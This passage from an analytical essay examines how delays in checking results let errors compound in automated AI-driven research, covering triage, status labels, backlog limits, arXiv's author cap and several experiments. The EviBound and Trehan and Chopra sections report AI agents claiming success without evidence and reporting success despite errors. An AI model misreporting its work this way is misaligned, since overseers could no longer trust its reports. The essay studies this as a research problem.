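Fast reuse undermines this argument, because interest in a finding becomes visible only after people have started building on it. Suppose a 30-day replication begins when a finding has three direct dependents. If a new dependent appears every 60 days, the finding will have about 3.5 when the replication ends. If one appears every day, it will have 33, and those may have dependents of their own. The policy breaks down when reuse gets faster and replication doesn't. If the replication took half a day, the finding with daily reuse would also end up with about 3.5.

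It also assumes that people stop using a finding once a replication has failed, which is doubtful given the citation record in psychology. Interest among AI agents may also be a poor guide to importance, since a lucky score can attract as much attention as a real improvement.

A pipeline can avoid some of the delay by predicting which results others will use. It can rank checks by multiplying the chance that a result is flawed by the number of dependents it is likely to gain, then dividing by the time the check would take. A benchmark with a 5% chance of a serious flaw and 200 expected dependents could spoil ten on average. An obscure finding with a 40% chance and five expected dependents could spoil two. If the checks take equally long, the pipeline should check the benchmark first, even though it is much more likely to be sound.

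It is easiest to predict how much later work will depend on a material when everyone starts with it. In the August 2026 study, people could have identified the shared survey and benchmarks as priorities for checking before the run began. Guessing which of about 150 new methods other agents would copy would have been much harder. For new results, the first few uses may be the best available sign of later dependence. A system that logs which files agents open could start a check when a result is first reused, without waiting for a citation.

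Prioritizing checks leaves many small errors in place. Suppose a thousand minor results each have two dependents and a 10% chance of a flaw. Together they would spoil about 200 dependents, far more than the benchmark would, but none of them would reach the top of the list.

### Sorting and labelling unchecked results

*The Verification Bottleneck*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, combines priorities with labels. It has three parts.

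*Epistemic triage* is a way to decide what people should check first, using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and searches for anomalies. In a prediction market, traders might buy a contract that pays $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents would mean the traders think the chance is roughly 30%. A statistical threshold might flag a result that is barely significant, and an anomaly search might flag an effect far larger than any similar one. All three methods are better at finding suspicious results than at finding plausible ones that are wrong. A market also needs informed traders and enough real replications to settle the contracts, which is difficult at the pace of an automated laboratory.

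*Verification cascades* give each result a status based on how thoroughly someone has checked it. Mo similarly proposes that automated checks cover everything, people inspect random samples and flagged items, and full human reviews cover only high-stakes claims. For example, a laboratory might label results "unchecked", "rerun" or "replicated". An agent could use an unchecked result to choose its next experiment, but a safety assessment could use only replicated ones. A conclusion should not get a higher label than the weakest result it depends on, because readers would then not see that a check was missing.

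The third part extends the idea of *provisional knowledge* to claims made by AI. People may use a provisional claim, but explicit conditions determine when its status changes. For example, the battery measurement could be labelled "rerun" when an outsider gets the same number from the original data, and lose that label if anyone finds a mistake in the script. Mo adds that agents with a good record in one field could get lighter checks there, while new applications would get heavier ones.

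Labels don't stop anyone from building on a result, just as retraction notices did not keep retracted trials out of later systematic reviews. Labels would work better if the software that starts an experiment checked them and blocked any result whose status was too low. Without such a rule, a label can also be lost when someone copies a number into a new document.

*The Verification Bottleneck* puts the recall of current AI checkers at only 21%. That figure matches o3's result from May 2025 and is out of date. Better checkers make triage less urgent, but as long as reviews produce false alarms, people still have to decide which reported errors to investigate.

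### Producing less when the backlog grows

All of these designs assume that results will be checked within a predictable time, which is no longer true when the backlog of unchecked results keeps growing. A pipeline can prevent this by limiting the size of the backlog. If a group checks 50 results a day and allows a backlog of at most 500, no result waits longer than ten days. Once the backlog is full, the group can add only 50 results a day, even if it could produce 150.

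Limiting the backlog reduces output, although the group can lose less by moving some of its producers to checking. The limit can also encourage bad checks, because people who want to publish need the backlog to shrink, and the quickest way to do that is to approve results without looking closely.

In October 2026 arXiv, the world's largest server for preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), introduced a limit on output. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how many papers one person could write, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have made that limit much less clear. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

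Since 1 October, arXiv has let each person submit up to two new papers per calendar month and have up to three submissions active at once. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The limit does not change with the size of the backlog.

The preprint server's cap on submissions per author did not reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the policy by, and submissions might have been even higher without the cap. But a limit per person doesn't limit the total, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach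 October's number.

The limit is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) noted that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not every author, and expected large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of capping submissions. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, and how much science enters the record each month now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people are doing. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. The objection is strong against a uniform cap, which slows careful and careless authors equally. It is weaker against limiting output in general, because if people build on papers faster than anyone can check them,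 they have to build more slowly, check faster or accept more errors.

arXiv's cap protects moderators more than it protects readers. Moderators decide whether a submission is scholarly, original and in the right category, but they don't carry out peer review. A paper can pass moderation in a few days and still wait years for a check that could expose its flaw. A research group that wanted to limit *verification latency* would have to tie its output to completed checks of the results themselves. For example, it could let each agent start a new result only after one of its earlier results had passed.

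### Choosing a design

Whether work should wait for a check depends on how long the check takes, how much damage an error would do and whether people could undo that damage. Drug trials show that a long check can still be worth waiting for. Waiting three days makes little sense for an experiment that takes an hour and produces only a file that somebody can reliably find and delete later.

Most pipelines will need several of these designs at once. Automated research could reasonably start by recording dependencies throughout, allowing one unchecked layer for ordinary experiments, checking shared benchmarks early, and requiring a check before anything irreversible. The limit on the backlog then keeps waits short enough for the other rules to be tolerable.

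| Design | Checking delay it suits | Cost of error it suits | Reversibility it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Short, or long if the next step can wait | High | None: it is the right choice before an irreversible step |
| Provisional use with recorded dependencies and rollback | Longer than the time it takes to build the next step | Low, mostly wasted work | High: people must be able to find and withdraw every dependent |
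| Most relied-on results first | Too long or expensive to check everything | High for a few results, low for the rest | Moderate: errors in minor results may stay for years |
| Limit on unchecked layers | A few times as long as building a step | Moderate, and higher the more steps rest on the flaw | Moderate: people must be able to undo a few steps |
| Limit on output | Growing because results arrive faster than checks | Higher than the value of the lost output | Depends on what people may do with a result while it waits |

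## Is the delay in checking the deciding factor?

All the designs in the previous section take time or computing, or reduce output, and how much of this is worth accepting depends partly on how much damage the delay in checking does. A clean experiment would give several research teams the same problems and the same checker, and vary only whether the verdicts arrive before anyone reuses a finding, after one later step, or after ten. If the teams with late verdicts did much worse, delay would be the cause. None of the experiments below has this design. Two compare early checks with no checks, and another compares lenient checks with strict ones.

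### Checking before reuse

*PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents in several steps. One example question is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. An agent has to find the date and the president, then his wife, then her birthday. If it picks Ronald Reagan instead of Jimmy Carter, it can still look up his wife's birthday and subtract correctly, but the answer will be wrong even though every later step looks right.

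In PANINI-DR, one agent proposes an answer to each step and cites its sources. A second agent, the Verifier, judges whether the sources support the answer and rule out plausible alternatives. If the Verifier rejects an answer, it explains why, and the first agent can try again up to five times. To measure the effect of this checking, Turali and colleagues removed the Verifier and the checks on sources but kept the rest of the system.

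| Test | Score with checks | Score without checks | Median prompt tokens per question, with and without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 150 questions (identify something from detailed clues) | 73.3% | 57.3% | 1,042,000 and 453,000 |
| FRAMES, 200 questions (combine facts from several sources) | 79.5% | 69.5% | 125,000 and 35,000 |
| MoNaCo, 200 questions (many answers are lists, scored from 0 to 1) | 0.583 | 0.517 | 288,000 and 47,000 |

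On BrowseComp-Plus, the checks added 24 correct answers. That gain is unlikely to be luck, since three runs of the full system got 110, 107 and 110 questions right. But the checks also multiplied the number of prompt tokens (the text sent to the language model) by 2.3 on BrowseComp-Plus and by about six on MoNaCo.

Part of the gain came from extra research rather than from stopping errors from spreading. The Verifier accepted 101 proposals after rejecting an earlier attempt at the same step, and 77 of them had a new answer or new sources. So the Verifier often sent the first agent back to look for something better. Extra research without feedback would probably have helped less. When Turali and colleagues kept the checks and let the agents take four times as many steps, the system used 2.8 times as many tokens, but its score rose only from 73.3% to 76.0%.

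More checking didn't always help. With a limit of two retries, the system scored 72.0%, almost as high as with five. With a limit of ten, it scored only 66.0%, even though every finding it recorded had passed its check. Each limit was tested in only one run, so the drop may be partly chance.

The experiment is good evidence that checks help when later steps build on earlier ones. But it doesn't show how much of that benefit depends on checking early, because no version of the system checked the same findings after later steps had used them.

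#### Claims without evidence

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested gates on a more basic problem: agents that report work without evidence that they did it. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted eight small machine learning tasks. When the agents were told to criticise their own work but had no gates, they claimed success on all eight tasks, and none of the claims passed a later check. With two gates, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the eighth. All eight tasks took 26 minutes with the gates and 24 without them.

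The first gate rejects a plan that doesn't name the files and measurements that would prove success. After the run, the second gate checks the experiment log to confirm that the run finished and the files exist.

The contrast is less stark than it looks, partly because the agents without gates didn't have to log anything and so could fail the later check even on a task they had completed properly. In a third version, which had only the second gate, that gate stopped two unsupported claims after the runs had finished. Chen counts these as failures, but neither claim got through, so for those two tasks the first gate mainly prevented wasted work. The task-by-task results show that the first gate also blocked a task that the version without it had completed.

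Both gates test whether evidence exists, so neither would detect that a model was trained on mislabelled pictures. Chen ran each version once and argues that one run is enough, because a log entry either exists or doesn't. That is true within a single run, but the same agent might log its work properly the next time. Chen also scored the tasks separately, so the experiment did not measure how far a false claim spreads.

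#### Four attempts at a paper

Errors did spread when Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked AI agents to turn four machine learning ideas into finished papers, as they report in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Three attempts failed, and a conference that required AI first authors accepted the paper from the fourth.

In one failed project, the agent made an error while rebuilding the existing system that the new idea was supposed to improve. It then simplified the project several times and never looked for the cause. In another, a training run hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler standard one. In a third case, agents tested a hypothesis even though the system they were comparing against was performing 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless.

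Delay was not the main problem. An evaluating agent reviewed the experiments as part of the pipeline, but it relied on the executing agent's reports and did not examine the raw logs. The executing agent reported success, and the evaluator tended to agree. The check was quick but had low *recall*, so it missed the errors, and a faster check would have missed them too. Trehan and Chopra recommend checking against raw data at every stage. Their study covered only four ideas, and they did not test their remedies in controlled comparisons. Their agents and Chen's also ran on models that are now well behind the best, so current agents may fail less often.

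### When stricter checks did not help

If the quality of checks matters so much, stricter checks should lead to better results. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*. They preregistered the experiment, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the main data.

1. A small language model proposed 20 rules for a practical problem. In one domain the rules decided the order of jobs in a factory. In the other they decided how much computing a vehicle should hand over to roadside computers, using the recorded movements of Beijing taxis.
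2. For comparison, a program generated 20 random rules of the same kind.
3. Three checkers (weak, standard and strict) each filtered the same two sets. The strict one added a stress test, such as assuming the worst radio connection for every task.
4. From the rules that passed, the system picked the one with the best score on practice data, and scored it once on new data.

They repeated this 100 times in each domain. First they tested whether the checkers differed by giving them 429 artificial rules. In the factory domain the three checkers rejected 0%, 1.7% and 10.9% of these, but in the vehicle domain they were hard to tell apart, rejecting 34.8%, 35.5% and 36.1%.

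They predicted that the language model's lead over random rules would grow as the checks got stricter. In the factory domain, the lead was 0.28 with the weak and standard checkers and 0.38 with the strict one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.11). In the vehicle domain, the lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.06, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0013).

The checks seldom changed the outcome. The weak and standard checkers led to the same choice in 199 of the 200 language-model sessions. The strict checker led to a different choice from the standard one in 14 factory sessions, and ten of those choices were better. In the vehicle domain it changed 23 choices and improved one. In one session the stress test threw out a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the new data, and its replacement scored zero. The models earlier in this reference leave out the possibility that a strict check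 rejects a good result.

The main measure, the language model's lead over the random rules, would miss any improvement that was equal for both sets, because the strict checker filtered the random rules too. But the direct effect on the language model's own rules was also small. Their average score was about 0.10 higher with the strict checker than with the weak one in the factory domain, and about 0.02 lower in the vehicle domain.

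Chen, Zhang and Zhang suspect that the range of proposals matters more than how strict the check is, because a filter can't pick a rule that nobody proposed. Adding the random rules to the language model's set would have raised the factory score by 1.52 but would not have helped in the vehicle domain. They noticed this after seeing the data and have preregistered a follow-up to test it.

The proposer was also a tiny model, with half a billion parameters, and the best of its 20 rules did worse than the best of 20 random ones about half the time. A stronger model might propose more good rules for a strict checker to choose from.

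This experiment doesn't test chains of dependent results, because each session produced one rule and nothing built on it. Every check also came before the final score, so the delay was the same in all conditions. The proposer got feedback only from the standard checker, whereas in PANINI-DR the feedback led to new research. The results are therefore compatible, since a check may do little as a final filter but still help a lot when its verdict changes the next attempt.

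### How many errors start, and which failures people see

The number of false findings depends first on what researchers test and how well they test it. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2018) models a community that tests new hypotheses and sometimes replicates old ones. In its optimistic scenario, 10% of new hypotheses are true, studies detect true hypotheses 80% of the time, and 5% of studies of false hypotheses come out positive.

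If 100 of 1,000 new hypotheses are true, and 80 of the true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones give a positive result, then 64% of the positive findings are true. Halving the false-positive rate raises this to 78%. Doubling the share of true hypotheses instead, perhaps through better theory, raises it to 80%.

Replication also helps. If researchers replicate all 125 positive findings and keep those that hold up, 64 true findings and about two false ones remain, so 97% are true. Doubling the number of replications gives more findings a successful replication, but it doesn't change how strongly each success supports a finding. This is why McElreath and Smaldino find that the replication rate has "remarkably little impact" on how far people can trust a finding with a given replication record. Aiming replications at uncertain findings sorts hypotheses more quickly, but it also hardly affects that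 trust.

Replications also have the same weaknesses as the original studies. In the pessimistic scenario, one new hypothesis in 1,000 is true, studies detect 60% of the true ones, and the false-positive rate is 10%. A positive finding then has only a 0.6% chance of being true, and one successful replication raises that to just 3.5%, even without publication bias. Faster replication of that quality would not help much.

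In the model, hypotheses don't depend on one another, so a false finding does no more harm by standing for ten years than for ten days. The model shows that error rates matter, but it doesn't rule out that delay also matters when people build on findings.

#### Failed tests that nobody reports

A false claim can also survive many quick tests if people hear only about the positive results. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) models how a community comes to accept a claim as fact. In the model, researchers keep testing the claim, journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones, and readers update their beliefs without allowing for the unpublished ones.

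Suppose tests give a false positive 5% of the time and miss a true effect 40% of the time. Out of every 1,000 tests of a false claim, 50 come out positive and 950 negative. If journals publish a tenth of the negative results, readers see 50 successes and 95 failures. They should still become more confident in the claim, according to the standard rule for updating beliefs. A success is 12 times as likely if the claim is true (60% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 12. A failure is only 2.4 times as likely if the claim is false (95% against 40%), so it divides the odds by 2.4. If journals published a fifth of the negative results, readers would see 190 failures, enough to outweigh the successes.

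Nissen and colleagues find a similar threshold in their full calculation. With these error rates and a high standard of proof, a false claim is likely to become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. Real publication rates can be lower. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials in which journals published 37 of 38 positive studies as positive but only three of 24 negative studies as negative.

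Demanding more evidence does not always help. If most published tests of a false claim strengthen belief in it, waiting for more of them makes the mistake more certain, and faster testing brings the community to the wrong answer sooner. The problem shrinks if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, which may happen because a failure to confirm an accepted claim is surprising. It grows if researchers try several analyses and report the one that works. When this raises the actual false-positive rate to 25% while readers assume 5%, some false claims become accepted even if journals publish everything.

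The two models give different results for hiding unsuccessful first tests. McElreath and Smaldino find that it is often harmless or even useful, because publishing them all would use up the effort available for replication. Nissen and colleagues model a single claim, with no others competing for attention, and find no benefit in hiding any results. In both models, hiding failed follow-up tests does harm. The alignment agents in the August 2026 study posted the score of each completed method on a shared forum, which should reduce this bias inside the laboratory. The bias could return if a paper reported only the best-scoring method.

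### Halving the error rate or halving the delay

A research group with a limited budget might have to choose between making fewer mistakes and finding them sooner. The simple growth model from earlier provides a way to compare the two. In that model, a flawed result and its *descendants* number e^R on average by the time someone exposes the flaw, where R is the *latency ratio*.

Suppose a group produces 1,000 results, and a tenth of them contain a flaw of their own. Suppose also that every flawed result does equal harm, whether the flaw is its own or inherited from a result it builds on.

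| Latency ratio | Flawed results now | With half the error rate | With half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 149 | 75 | 122 |
| 1 | 272 | 136 | 165 |
| 1.39 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 2,009 | 1,004 | 448 |

When the latency ratio R is below about 1.39, halving the error rate reduces the total harm more than halving the delay does. Halving the error rate divides the total by 2, while halving the delay divides it by e^(R/2), and the two are equal when R is 2 ln 2. At low ratios, most of the harm comes from the original mistakes, which faster checking doesn't prevent. Errors that descend from those mistakes cause most of the harm only at high ratios.

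The balance shifts if a descendant does more harm than an original mistake. If it does c times as much, the dividing line is at

R = 2 ln(1 + 1/√c).

The value of c could be 4 if, for example, each descendant is a larger and more expensive project. Halving the delay is then the better option when the ratio is above about 0.81.

Delay matters this much only because errors compound. If dependents never gained dependents of their own, a ratio of 3 would produce 400 flawed results. Halving the error rate would reduce that to 200, and halving the delay would reduce it to 250. If every flawed result did equal harm, halving the error rate would then be the better choice at every ratio.

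By a crude estimate, an average of 0.4 systematic reviews depended on each retracted medical trial before its retraction, and the chain of dependents usually ended after a few links. If so, preventing bad trials would do more good than retracting them twice as fast, although the estimate leaves out other kinds of dependents. A method that the alignment agents posted halfway through a run might gain four to 37 direct dependents before the later checks. The delay probably matters more for these agents, but only for flaws that pass from one method to the next, and a small team can't keep growing its output exponentially.

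If the delay in checking is long enough, lowering the error rate won't stop errors from compounding. When each descendant gets its own check and the latency ratio is 1.6, a family of errors can grow without end. Halving the error rate reduces the number of families that start, but each can still grow without end. Halving the delay lowers the ratio to 0.8, and the average family then stops at five errors, including the original.

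#### Quick checks or thorough ones

A group could also replace a slow check that finds every flaw with one that takes half as long and misses some. Suppose the group repeats the quick check until it finds the flaw, and each attempt is independent. The quick check then leaves fewer flawed results than the slow one if its recall is above x/(1 + x), where x is e^(R/2) and R is the latency ratio of the slow check. When that ratio is 1, the quick check has to find at least 62% of flaws on each attempt. When it is 3, the quick check has to find at least 82%, because flawed results multiply more during the delay each miss adds. The required recall is even higher if the quick check keeps missing the same errors, as AI checkers often do.

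### Later work as a test of earlier work

Building on a result can also expose its flaws. In a small example from research on cumulative knowledge processes, Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) thank Anna Brandenberger and Peter Gacs for spotting mistakes in an earlier version of *Is This Correct?*, and Brandenberger is the first author of the follow-up.

Some mistakes were found in other ways. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues credit Luke Podwojski and Serte Donderwinkel with finding and correcting several errors in the proofs through careful reading. Brandenberger and colleagues had built on the first paper without noticing that one of its theorems gave the wrong checking depth.

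Building on a result works as a check only if a flaw causes a failure that people notice and trace to its source. In the earlier example, it took ten dependents on average to expose a flaw. That would fit a field where half of the dependents fail visibly and people trace one in five of those failures to the right cause. If nine in ten fail visibly and people trace two-thirds of those failures correctly, exposing a flaw takes fewer than two dependents on average.

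Software often meets both conditions. If a program crashes whenever it calls a new library function, the programmer sees the crash and can test the function separately. Mathematicians have a similar advantage when a false lemma leads to a contradiction, but they may have to search a long argument to find the faulty step.

The battery story is a harder case. A pack that wears out early is a visible failure, but the engineers could blame the cooling, the charger or a bad batch of cells before they suspect a published measurement. The estimate for the bus fleet might not fail visibly until the buses had been running for years. The Camp David error would cause no visible failure at all, since the wrong president still leads to a believable age.

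An agent can also see a failure and work around it. In Trehan and Chopra's projects, the error in the rebuilt system caused trouble, but the agent simplified the project instead of looking for the cause. Building exposes flaws only if the builder stops to investigate, and an agent under a time limit has a reason to skip the investigation.

Other people also have to learn about the failures. Suppose ten groups build on a false finding, nine get nowhere, and one gets a lucky result that seems to fit. If only the lucky group publishes, nobody else hears of the nine failures, which were useful tests, and the literature gains a second paper in favour of the finding, as in Nissen and colleagues' model.

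Automated systems could make failures much easier to trace, because software can record every step with little extra effort. An early example is Adam, a robot scientist that made discoveries in yeast genetics in the 2000s. Ding and colleagues point out that Adam and related systems recorded their hypotheses and the origin of each claim in a form that other software could read. But many newer systems have been released without seeds or execution traces. If later work built on one of them failed, it would be hard to find which earlier step caused the failure.
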